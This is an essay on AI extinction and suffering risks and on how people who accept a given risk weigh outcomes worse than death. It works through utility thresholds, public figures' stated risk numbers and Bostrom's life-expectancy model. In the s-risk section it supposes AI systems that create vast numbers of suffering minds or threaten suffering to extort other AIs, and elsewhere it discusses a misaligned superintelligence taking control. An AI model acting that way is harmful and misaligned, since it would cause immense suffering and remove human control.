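# Do people who accept large risks from AI weigh the worst outcomes?

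## What it means to weigh a catastrophic outcome

Advanced artificial intelligence could bring cures for most diseases, much longer lives and great wealth. Some researchers think that it could also kill everyone, because engineers may soon build machines that are far better than people at whatever it takes to control the world, and nobody has a reliable way to give such machines human goals. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, puts the danger well into double-digit percentages, while others put it close to zero. Even two people who agree that the chance of extinction is 5% can still disagree about whether that risk is worth accepting.

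Someone might accept a 5% chance that everyone dies for a 95% chance of a very good future, and real people say similar things. In the comments on Häggström's newsletter, one reader wrote that they would "absolutely accept 1%" and would think seriously about 20%, if the prize were good lives of a thousand years for current and future generations. The worst outcome the reader considers is extinction, and they don't mention a future in which people survive and suffer terribly. The reader is open to such risks because they think that without superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), humanity runs a very high risk of dying out within a thousand years anyway, or of ending up under a dictatorship.

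We can't tell from the percentage alone whether this person has weighed the worst outcomes or left some of them out, so we first consider what we can learn from it.

### Expected utility and its scale

The standard way to weigh an unlikely disaster is to calculate expected utility. Each possible outcome gets a number, called its utility, for how much the person wants it. Expected utility is the sum of these utilities, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences over gambles meet a few conditions chooses as if they were maximising expected utility. The textbook chapter *Risk* lists five conditions: completeness (the person can rank any two options), transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), continuity, independence (a part that two gambles share makes no difference to the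 choice between them) and reduction (a gamble whose prizes are gambles counts the same as a single gamble with the same overall odds). Continuity is the condition that causes problems when an outcome is catastrophic.

The construction works by asking about gambles. Let A be the very good future, B the world roughly as it is, and C extinction. Raise the risk of C until the person no longer cares whether they get B for certain or take the gamble between A and C. Call that risk r. It is the person's acceptable-risk threshold, and at that point

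(1 − r) × u(A) + r × u(C) = u(B),

which rearranges to

(u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(B)) = (1 − r) / r.

The left side is the loss from extinction divided by the gain from the good future, both measured relative to the present. With a threshold of 5% it equals 19, so this person treats extinction as nineteen times as bad as the good future is good. A threshold of 2% gives 49, and a threshold of 20% gives 4. Even someone who would accept a 20% chance of extinction may therefore consider it much worse than the good future is good.

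The zero point and unit of a utility scale are conventions, as they are for temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degrees of different sizes, but on both scales the difference between freezing and boiling is twice the difference between freezing and 50°C (122°F). Similarly, we can multiply all of one person's utilities by a positive number and add a constant without changing any of their choices, so extinction can have a utility of 0, −19 or 1,000. Only the ratios between differences in utility are meaningful, and we can measure those by offering the person gambles.

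Comparing different people is harder. Suppose one person has a threshold of 2% and another of 20%. Their ratios, 49 and 4, differ, but the second person may mind extinction less, or may want the good future more, perhaps because they are ill and expect to die without it. Neither person's choices can show which explanation is right, because each person's utility is measured in their own unit. The LessWrong essay *VNM expected utility theory* calls this kind of utility a "decision utility", a number that describes how someone chooses, and warns that sharing it out between people means sharing power rather than welfare. We need evidence beyond the thresholds to say that someone who accepts the risk "cares less" about extinction than a critic does.

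People can also weigh extinction against a personal benefit. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* describes people who value humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as their own career. A one per cent chance of losing that future therefore matters less to them than losing a tenth of their career. If calling off a project with that risk would set their career back by more than a tenth, they go ahead, having considered extinction and done the arithmetic correctly.

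### Extinction and what may be worse

Extinction risk is the probability that all humans die. People often confuse it with existential risk, which also includes the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, and with "p(doom)", an informal term for someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Such a catastrophe may include a loss of control that leaves everyone alive, so accepting "5% doom" may not mean accepting a 5% chance of extinction.

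An outcome is worse than death for a person if they would give up their life to avoid it. The usual example is unbearable pain with no prospect of relief. People's preferences differ, so a condition that is worse than death for one patient can be bearable for another.

An s-risk (short for suffering risk) is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. For instance, an AI system indifferent to suffering might create enormous numbers of sentient programs as workers or inside simulations, or one powerful AI system might threaten to cause suffering to extort something from another. Humanity may well survive in such a future, and most of the beings in it may even be happy. If ten trillion trillion miserable beings lived alongside a happy population ten billion times larger, the suffering would still be astronomical in scale, although few people would call such a future an existential catastrophe.

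Worse-than-death outcomes and s-risks overlap, but they are not the same. The torture of one person can be worse than death but is far too small in scale to be an s-risk. An s-risk might fall entirely on artificial minds and affect no one answering the question today. Someone who thinks only of themselves and their family could therefore understand s-risks and still give most of them little weight.

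### Whether an outcome can be infinitely bad

Some people feel that no benefit could justify any chance of the very worst outcomes. The natural way to express this is to assign those outcomes infinite disutility, a value so low that no finite benefit could make up for any positive probability of them. (Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward in heaven outweighs every earthly cost, has the same structure with the sign reversed.) Infinite disutility conflicts with the continuity axiom. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, the axiom requires some probability r, above 0 and below 1, at which they are indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives C with probability r and A otherwise. But if u(C) is minus infinity, the gamble's expected utility, (1 − r) × u(A) + r × u(C), is also minus infinity, however small r is. The gamble is therefore always worse than B, and the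 required probability does not exist.

The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson points out in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* that, under continuity, no outcome is so bad that one should refuse to risk it for a high enough chance of a marginal improvement. However implausible this sounds, it fits how people behave. Someone might cross a road, realise that they dropped a £5 note on the other side, and go back for it. At best they end up £5 better off, and at worst a car kills them. If their own death were infinitely bad, they would leave the money where it is. If the extra crossing carries a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of death, going back implies that death is only finitely bad, at most about a hundred million times as bad as losing £5.

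The test is a good one for people who casually say that their own death would be infinitely bad, but it proves less than it seems to. Stefánsson adds in a footnote that people who take such risks may not think of the catastrophe at all. If the pedestrian goes back for the note without thinking about cars, they are being inattentive, and we can't infer how bad they think death is. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, raise another difficulty. They agree that most of us take small risks of death for small gains, but they say the question is whether somebody who refused would be unreasonable, and common practice doesn't answer that.

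Extinction is also a different outcome from one's own death. Stefánsson imagines a fantastic society that could gain one extra minute of happy life for one person, at some risk of existential catastrophe. Plenty of people who would cross the road for £5 would turn this down at any odds. So would anyone who follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. (Bostrom's more recent life-expectancy model often favours accepting high risks.)

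Häggström tries to extend the road test to extinction. Every crossing, he argues, has some chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War. He puts that chance above 10<sup>−30</sup>. A person who thinks extinction infinitely bad can still go out for lunch without contradiction despite this risk, because staying at home also has some chance of setting off a catastrophe. They only have to choose the option with the lower probability of extinction, and nobody knows which that is. But every decision they make then depends on guesses about absurdly small differences in the odds of extinction, and money, pleasure and even their own safety matter only as tie-breakers.

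The road test shows almost nothing about how people weigh endless suffering, because a pedestrian risks death and injury but not that. Someone could consider death finitely bad and endless suffering infinitely bad, and still cross roads like anyone else.

There is a more theoretical objection to infinite disutility, which goes back to the philosopher Larry Temkin. Consider a ladder of incomes that starts above a million dollars a year and falls one dollar at a time to zero. Most people would risk losing one dollar for a good enough chance of gaining one. Many of the same people would refuse any risk of losing everything for the sake of one extra dollar. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that these two attitudes clash, given transitivity and the principle that swapping a prize for an equally good one leaves a gamble's value unchanged. With five outcomes from a (best) to e (worst), the steps are:

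1. b is as good as some gamble between a and c, c is as good as some gamble between b and d, and d is as good as some gamble between c and e.
2. Replace d, inside the gamble that matches c, with the gamble that matches d. Now c is as good as something that contains a risk of e.
3. Replace c, inside the gamble that matches b, in the same way. Now b is as good as a gamble that can at best yield a, and that contains a risk of e.

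If each of the three gambles has a 90% chance of its better prize, the risk of e is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. For a ladder of a million steps, the risk would be a decimal point followed by about a million zeros and then a one. Even that risk would be unacceptable if e had infinite disutility, because it is above zero. Stefánsson reaches the same result by replacing the swapping principle with the assumption that better odds can always offset a slightly worse bad prize.

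One way out for the believer is to deny that small steps lead all the way down, and hold that one of the steps is infinitely large or is a loss on a dimension that takes absolute priority over the others. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz themselves are suspicious of the innocent-looking claim that a small loss can always be offset. They compare it to the sorites, the old puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. For suffering, a lot then depends on whether "endless" is meant literally. A billion years of torment is a finite number of seconds, so one can reach it from a pinprick by adding a second at a time. The proof doesn't apply to torment that never stops, because no finite number of steps reaches it.

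None of this makes it irrational to accept a 5% risk from AI, even for someone who shares the intuition about the extra minute of happy life. That intuition concerns small gains, and the possible gain from AI is enormous. Stefánsson develops a weaker form of continuity that allows a person to refuse to risk catastrophe for a small gain but accept the risk for a large enough one. He finds it "too extreme" to reject every gamble that carries any chance of catastrophe, however large the gain.

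One can also argue for refusing outright without appealing to infinities. The LessWrong post *How reasonable is taking extinction risk* compares continued risk-taking to playing a hundred rounds of Russian roulette for a million dollars a round. The chance of surviving all hundred is about one in 80 million, so the winnings hardly matter. This is a good argument against accepting a 5% risk repeatedly, but it doesn't settle whether to accept it once.

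### Four explanations of the same answer

The person who accepts a 5% risk of extinction might have a threshold of 10%. If the present is worth 0 and the good future +1, that threshold places extinction at −9. The gamble is then worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = +0.50, so they take it. The forum post *AI and non existence* objects that people wrongly call death the worst case, since an AI might torture us for billions of years, and asks readers whether they would still gamble with a 0.5% chance of hell. If that 0.5% comes out of the chance of the good future, the gamble is worth 0.495 − 0.005 × S, where S is how bad hell is. The person should then refuse if S is above 99, meaning hell is more than eleven times as bad as extinction. If they think the chance of hell is 0.01%, S has to exceed 4,999.

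**Neglect** means that the person left hell out of the sum without judging that it deserved no weight. Their +0.50 therefore doesn't account for every outcome. Whoever posed the question may have left hell out. In *Government regulation of AI is like pressing a big red danger button*, Chace describes a button that he has put to his audiences, with only two possible outcomes: long, healthy and prosperous lives for everyone, or extinction, which has a 2% to 25% chance.

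**A floor at death** means that the person knows about hell but scores it no lower than extinction. With S held at 9, the gamble is worth +0.45, hardly less than before. Some people hold this floor by conviction. They may believe that life is always worth having, or that there is hope of rescue while anyone survives, and they would presumably want to stay alive through terrible pain too. Others have the floor only by default, because people usually speak of death as the worst that can happen or because their model scores lives from zero upwards. If asked about a dying relative in agony, they might readily agree that some states are worse than death, but they have never applied that thought to AI. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Why are we so complacent about AI hell* asserts that virtually everyone would rather die than suffer indefinitely. If that is right, few people hold the floor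 by conviction, and most of the floors we meet are defaults.

People with **a different utility scale** have considered the same outcomes as their critics but disagree about how much worse some are than others. This often comes from the person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist or will exist anyway. On that view, extinction is a loss of about eight billion lives. A critic who counts future generations might use Bostrom's conservative figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future people, which Häggström cites, and see a loss more than a million times as large. If the risk of extinction is one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 lives on the first view and ten billion on the second.

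**Deliberate acceptance** means the person has considered the worst outcomes and judged them too unlikely to matter, or outweighed by other considerations. They may put the chance of hell at one in a million. They may also think the alternative is dangerous, as Häggström's reader does. If humanity faced a 10% chance of extinction without AI, a 5% chance with it would be an improvement. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he would accept perhaps a 2% risk of existential catastrophe in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and he at least chose that number deliberately.

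These explanations can overlap. A person may deliberately accept extinction and also neglect s-risks, or hold both a person-affecting view and a default floor. But the explanations lead us to expect different answers if we name the worst outcome and ask the person again.

| Explanation | What happens to the acceptable risk | A follow-up question that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect | It falls, perhaps a lot | Had you thought of this outcome before? |
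| Floor at death, by default | It barely moves until the person compares the outcome with death, then falls | Would you rather die than live through it? |
| Floor at death, by conviction | It barely moves, even after that comparison | Would you say the same about a hopeless and agonising illness? |
| Different utility scale | It may move, but the gap with critics remains when both sides use the same probabilities | Whose lives and experiences count? |
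| Deliberate acceptance | It stays put, and the person already has a rough probability in mind | How likely would the outcome have to be for you to refuse? |

A fall in the threshold is weaker evidence of neglect than the first row suggests. Naming a horrible outcome hints that it is likely enough to mention, and people may give a vivid description more weight than its probability warrants. *AI and non existence* also gives the probability, so a reader who had put hell at one in a billion might refuse the gamble at 0.5% without having neglected anything. A cleaner version would name the outcome, ask the person how likely they think it is, and then ask about the gamble.

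## People who name the extinction risk they would accept

Few people have said publicly how much extinction risk they would accept. Far more have estimated how large the risk is, and the two numbers are easy to confuse. An engineer who says that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and then goes back to building it may find that risk appalling but believe that quitting wouldn't change it. Most listeners will conclude that the engineer finds 10% acceptable.

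### Aaronson's 2%

Scott Aaronson is unusual in having given both numbers. He first gave the risk he would accept in *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post of February 2023. He calls the highest risk a person would take for the answers to humanity's greatest questions their "Faust parameter", and wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

Aaronson would accept this risk in exchange for knowledge. He imagines a language model that explains quantum gravity, what came before the Big Bang and why there is anything at all, but he adds that he wouldn't want the answers if the human race died immediately afterwards. This trade doesn't include cures for diseases or longer lives, so he might accept a higher risk for those.

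Some readers mistook the 2% threshold for Aaronson's estimate of the danger, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked him why it was "merely" 2%. In his next post, Aaronson pointed out that he had never given 2% as his estimate. He then gave an estimate that was, confusingly, also about 2%, for the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central causal role in human extinction. The two numbers cover slightly different outcomes, because the threshold was for existential catastrophe, which can leave people alive. One commenter on the first post did distinguish the threshold from the estimate. This reader took the threshold of 0.02 as given and argued that nobody could reasonably put the probability of doom below about 0.3. If that is right, Aaronson should oppose the technology, even without changing his mind about how bad extinction is.

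Aaronson has other reasons for going ahead besides the Faustian bargain. He thinks AI is at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in ending it, and he put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century well above 2% even before AI, because of nuclear war, climate change and collapsing ecosystems. If AI causes extinction in two futures out of a hundred and prevents it in two others, it leaves the overall risk unchanged, and its other benefits decide whether to go ahead. He also distrusts confident opposition to new technology. The campaigners who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 80s were sure they were saving the world, and in his view they made it burn more fossil fuel. He favours proceeding "with extreme caution".

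The worst outcome he discusses is the end of humanity. He doesn't consider an AI that keeps people alive to suffer. It would be strange to put this down to a sunny imagination, as he calls the Holocaust the central event of his mental life. He also gives a reason for optimism that would apply to hell as much as to extinction. He doubts that very high intelligence combines easily with just any goal, because knowledge has, on the whole, improved people's goals as well as their abilities. If so, a superintelligence that wants to torture people is about as unlikely as one that wants to exterminate them. (This gives no protection against cruel people who have an obedient AI.)

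### Counting only the people alive now

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Nicholas Decker argues that everyone alive is already going to die, and that only artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people in all areas) could plausibly prevent this. Because he sees extinction as only bringing those deaths forward, he would rather develop AGI "even at a substantial risk of human extinction" than stop AI entirely. He doesn't say how large a risk is substantial. He believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, a claim that opinion polls can help to check.

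Decker says he counts people not existing as "a zero, not a negative number", but this explains very little of his tolerance for risk, which comes from the size of the possible gain and his decision to go by the preferences of people alive today. Suppose someone has 40 good years left and would get 1,000 if AI went well. If AI kills them tomorrow, they score zero, but they still lose the 40 years. If every year counts equally, they should accept a risk of death of up to 96%, because a 4% chance of 1,000 years is worth 40 years. (Bostrom's life-expectancy model gives 97% by similar reasoning.) Once future generations count too, the acceptable risk falls sharply, even though non-existence still scores zero.

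A commenter under the post pointed out that if the people alive now are the ones who matter, bringing their deaths forward is very serious, and "shuffling" is a poor word for it.

Decker's zero for non-existence leaves room for negative values, and a life of agony could have one. He mentions such futures in a single sentence, saying that for every conjecture of "negative, awful, terrible things" he can counter with an equal and opposite vision of goodness. He is writing about all the people who might ever exist, and he concludes that what is right for them is essentially unknowable. So he has noticed the worst outcomes and decided that they cancel out. For that to work, each awful future needs a good counterpart that is just as likely, and as good as the awful one is bad. Being able to imagine the counterpart doesn't show that either condition holds. Anyone who would refuse a day of the worst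 torture followed by a day of the greatest bliss already disagrees that the best outcomes are as good as the worst are bad.

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, holds a similar view and puts rough numbers on it. He argues that an AI powerful enough to endanger humanity would almost certainly be powerful enough to transform medicine. If we delay it by years or decades, a large share of the people alive today will die of illnesses and old age that it could have treated. For those people, he thinks going faster is the pragmatic choice if the risk of extinction is below about 15%, and he agrees that delay makes sense if it is above about 50%.

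These thresholds leave out how much a delay would reduce the risk of extinction, which matters more here than the size of the risk. About 60 million people die every year. If AI would have saved all of them, a year's delay would lead to 60 million deaths, while extinction would kill about eight billion people. The delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10%, well inside Barnett's range for going faster, should still want the delay if a year of safety research would remove a tenth of that risk, or one percentage point, but not if the research would achieve nothing.

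Barnett also grants that one could consistently argue for delay because a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with ours) would cause immense suffering. But he complains that the people who call for delay rarely argue this, and seem to him to care mostly about the survival of the human species as such. He doesn't work out how a small chance of immense suffering would affect his own 15%, and he doesn't need to in order to criticise their case.

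He also thinks that AIs that replaced us might build a civilisation as valuable as ours, though he calls the death of everyone alive at the time a terrible outcome. Some people in the field go further. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asking whether it is "so bad" that humans are not the final form of intelligent life. According to the same supplement, the Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for objecting to such a future. Someone who expects AIs to be worthy successors will see a 10% risk of extinction as much less bad than someone who expects nothing of value to follow us.

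### What the builders estimate

Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has put the danger at 10% to 20% for years. At an event covered in TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, he applied those figures to the chance that AI ends humanity, but judged the gamble worth taking, saying that "the probable positive scenario outweighs the negative scenario". In June 2025 he gave a different reason. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes him as saying that AI is coming whether or not he takes part, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He also said that even if it turned out badly, he would like to be alive to see it.

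Musk came closest to naming a threshold in an interview with *The Economist* in July 2026. The Chinese journalist 赵 reports in *马斯克最新访谈* that the interviewer asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10% to 20% chance of exploding and killing him. Musk said yes, and added that all we can do is make a bad result less likely. But a rocket passenger risks only their own life, so Musk could consistently board the rocket and refuse to launch eight billion people who haven't agreed to go. The question also leaves out outcomes worse than death, since an exploding rocket kills its passengers quickly.

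In the same interview, Musk predicted that within a decade humans will no longer run the world, according to International Business Times' *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'*. He still thinks abundance for everyone is the most likely outcome, so his 10% to 20% can't include every loss of control. Other people's p(doom) might include every such loss, and by that definition Musk's would be far above 20%.

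Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said there is a 10% to 25% chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which also covers outcomes short of extinction. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes him telling CNN that anybody who gives such numbers "is really just making a wild guess". A threshold doesn't have this weakness, because we decide for ourselves how much risk to accept. It's a pity that so few of these people have been willing to name the risk they would accept.

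The confusion between the two numbers became a public dispute in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* also quotes his follow-up, which called the risk from present models low and said he worries about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves.

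Many people took this as an announcement that Anthropic was willing to run a 10% risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compares it to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Others suspected a sales pitch. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who was shocked but thought that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" before the two companies' stock market listings. Marketing seems a poor explanation of Hubinger's post in particular, because a company that wants to impress investors would be unlikely to advertise that it has no plan.

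Hubinger never wrote that a 10% risk was acceptable. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, observes that Hubinger and Coxon agree that the danger is real and that companies are afraid to stop alone. Coxon resigned over it and Hubinger stayed. Coxon offered two explanations for his colleagues' behaviour. At OpenAI, he wrote, many "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which amounts to neglecting extinction itself rather than anything worse. At Anthropic, he thought, people understand the stakes but carry on because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. Coxon is inferring his colleagues' motives, though he did work at both companies.

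### Would others build it anyway?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude, has set out the company's version of this reasoning. He thinks that AI has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's entire future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He also writes that the benefits of advanced AI do not currently justify the danger of building superintelligence, so the risk he would accept to build it today is lower than the risk he estimates. The only viable justification he sees is that someone else may build it anyway, and he feels worse when he imagines a world without Anthropic than a world with it. It would therefore be wrong to infer from his job that he accepts the gamble.

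The forecasting project AI Impacts gives the general form of the argument. If you believe others will do the harmful thing whatever you choose, your choice adds little harm, so you may have reason to go ahead even though you would have refused if the decision had been yours alone.

Suppose the head of an AI company assigns a utility of 0 to the world as it is, +50 to a very good future and −1,000 to extinction. By the formula for thresholds, she would accept a risk of at most 4.8%. She thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing extinction and will otherwise bring the good future. If the decision were hers alone, building it would be worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −55, so she would refuse. But she is sure her rivals will build it.

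| What happens | Risk of extinction | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligence | 0% (from AI) | 0 |
| She quits and her rivals build it | 10% | −55 |
| She stays, and the race speeds up a little | 10.1% | −56.05 |
| She stays, and her caution makes everyone safer | 9.5% | −49.75 |

If her staying speeds up the race, she loses 1.05 units. A salary, a career and some influence worth 2 units to her outweigh this loss, even though she considers extinction twenty times as bad as the good future is good. If she believes that her company makes everyone safer, she gains 5.25 units by staying and needs no personal reward.

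In the same example, the worst outcomes still matter if her presence changes the risk. Suppose she values the catastrophe at −100,000, perhaps because she now fears endless torture rather than extinction. If her presence adds a tenth of a percentage point to the risk, the expected loss from staying is about 100 units, which no ordinary salary makes up for. But if she thinks she lowers the risk by half a point, staying is worth about 500 units. In that case, the worse she considers the outcome, the more reason she has to keep working. So the fact that someone builds AI doesn't show that they have failed to take its worst outcomes seriously.

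The argument depends heavily on the inputs to the third column, and a builder has an obvious incentive to misjudge them. In the TechRadar article, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies to Musk that it doesn't matter whether competitors get there first if the result is an uncontrolled superintelligence. If he is right, the half point of extra safety in the example would disappear, leaving only the salary.

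One test of whether people accept the risk for this reason is whether they would support a halt that bound everyone. The company head should, because she prefers 0 to every other row. The following examples fit this explanation. Carlsmith supports restraint of this kind, and Coxon raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow down automated AI development, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favours binding rules on the pace.

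Amodei is harder to judge. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is "fundamentally untenable", because if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast, and if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. He would rather deny those countries chips for a few years so that democracies can build more carefully. If he is right that nobody could enforce a halt, he is in the position of the company head. But believing this also means he doesn't have to say whether he would want a halt that worked. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, criticises him for affirming the race and ruling out most attempts to do anything about it. Musk probably fails the test, at least on his earlier statement, because someone who thinks the good scenario outweighs the bad one has a reason to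 build even if everybody else stops.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who want the race to end, think that "others will build it" only partly explains why people accept the risk. They write in If Anyone Builds It that engineers who now invoke China didn't do so when OpenAI began, and that anyone who thought both outcomes horrible would at least bring up a treaty. They suspect that AI researchers have got used to risks that would horrify other engineers. Bridge builders, for example, aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. They also guess that many executives don't quite believe their own words, because a person who really expected everyone to die would show some grief or horror. This "missing mood" is only weak evidence of neglect, since surgeons also discuss fatal complications calmly and we don't conclude that they have left death out of their calculations.

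### Which outcomes they name

| Person | Number | Bad outcomes named | Left out, or named without a weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | Accepts up to 2%; estimates about 2% | Existential catastrophe, extinction | Survival in extreme suffering |
| Decker | None; accepts a "substantial" risk | Extinction, unspecified awful futures | Awful futures, which he says good ones match |
| Barnett | Accepts up to about 15% | Extinction, loss of human power, immense suffering | Suffering plays no part in the 15% |
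| Musk | Estimates 10–20% | End of humanity, loss of control | Anything worse than death |
| Amodei | Estimates 10–25% | Extinction, slavery, tyranny | One figure covers all of them |
| Hubinger | Estimates more than 10% in a decade | Death of all humans | Anything worse than death |
| Carlsmith | Estimates at least 10%; rejects the gamble on its merits | Extinction, loss of human power, wrongs to AI minds | No separate odds for any of them |

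These statements are almost entirely about extinction, but often because of what people were responding to. Musk's interviewer asked about killer robots that end humanity and about an exploding rocket. Hubinger was replying, in a few lines on social media, to a post about AI killing everyone. Newspapers also print only a fraction of what people tell them. Decker and Barnett each spend about a sentence on futures worse than extinction, and if an editor had cut those sentences, both men would seem never to have considered such futures.

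People can also name an outcome without weighing it. Decker and Barnett have plainly thought of terrible futures, but neither says how likely one would have to be before he changed his mind. Aaronson at least gives a number, a Faust parameter of 0.02. Someone could ask him for a second Faust parameter, with the same answers as the prize but lasting torture instead of the catastrophe, and see how far below 0.02 it falls.

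## Bostrom's life-expectancy model, with and without outcomes worse than death

Decker and Barnett both argue that people alive today have so much to gain from AI that they should accept a substantial risk of dying from it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out how large that risk could be. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. Without a bypass, a patient with severe heart disease can expect to live several more months. The operation may kill them, but if it works they gain many years in better health. Bostrom thinks we are all in this position, because disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill about 170,000 people every day and will eventually kill the rest of us.

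The argument is surprising coming from Bostrom. Häggström notes in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's earlier papers on the quadrillions of people who might live in the far future are among the foundations of longtermism, the view that such people should weigh heavily in our decisions. In the 2026 paper, Bostrom sets these future people aside and adopts the person-affecting view.

### Launching now or never

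In the simplest version of the model, we either launch superintelligence immediately or never launch it. Bostrom assumes that without it the average person has 40 years left. Superintelligence could improve medicine enough to lower everyone's risk of death to that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries today. Roughly 0.07% of them die each year, and at that rate the average person would live about another 1,400 years (1/0.0007).

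Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so x has to be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The limit is this high because people stand to gain a life 35 times as long as the one they could lose.

Bostrom also gives a general formula that allows for changes in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

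Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after it. Both quality weights must be positive. If life after the launch is twice as good as now, the limit rises to 98.6%, and if it is ten times as good, to 99.7%. Quality makes little difference here because the extra years already far outnumber the 40 that people could lose. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33% at today's quality of life, 67% at twice that quality and 93% at ten times.

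Bostrom doesn't want people to take the 97% too seriously. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he picked the 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, and that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" on the strength of this model. He only meant to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk. (His own table of these limits is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", so one can forgive readers for missing this.)

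One commenter found a footnote in which Bostrom allows x to stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. By the same inequality, it would then be acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. The commenter finds this horrible, and argues that the original gamble is even worse because the surviving 3% could at least rebuild and have children. Bostrom replied that killing a random group of people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. He also pointed out that some people object to very unequal outcomes, which killing 97% of people would produce and a shared gamble would not. Both distinctions are reasonable, but the model doesn't include them.

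### Waiting for safer AI

We don't have to choose between now and never. If we wait, researchers may make AI safer, but people continue to die in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, at a continuous rate r, and finds that we should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If research removes 10% of the risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the formula gives 19%. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points. About 2.5% of people would die during that year, but the launch would have killed almost a fifth of them anyway, so the gain and loss from waiting are equal. Under this model, the best wait is about eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and a little over nine years if it starts at 50%. If research makes no progress, waiting has no benefit, and launching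 immediately is best even at a risk of 95%.

Two changes to the model make it more cautious. The first is a modest and ordinary discount rate of 3%, which means that a year of life counts for about 3% less for each year that it lies in the future. The 1,400 years then count for about 33, and the 40 years for about 18, so the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never version falls from 97% to about 44%.

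The other change is risk aversion. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot, although their life expectancy would be the same either way. Bostrom captures this with the utility function

u(x) = x<sup>1−γ</sup> / (1 − γ),

where x now stands for a person's total of discounted, quality-adjusted years, and a higher γ means more aversion to risk. He takes γ = 0.26 as a typical value from health economics. Someone with this γ would refuse the coin toss, but would accept it if the coin came up in their favour just over 60% of the time. Plenty of people would surely still refuse a bet with a nearly 40% chance of immediate death, and they would need a higher γ.

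The table gives the best waiting time if research removes 10% of the risk each year.

| Assumptions | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | Launch immediately | 6.7 years |
| The same, with γ = 0.26 | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

With the assumptions in the bottom row, the risk at launch is still 18% if it started at 20%, and 21% if it started at 50%. Risk aversion affects the answer less here than in the economist Charles Jones's models of growth and extinction, where the answer is highly sensitive to it.

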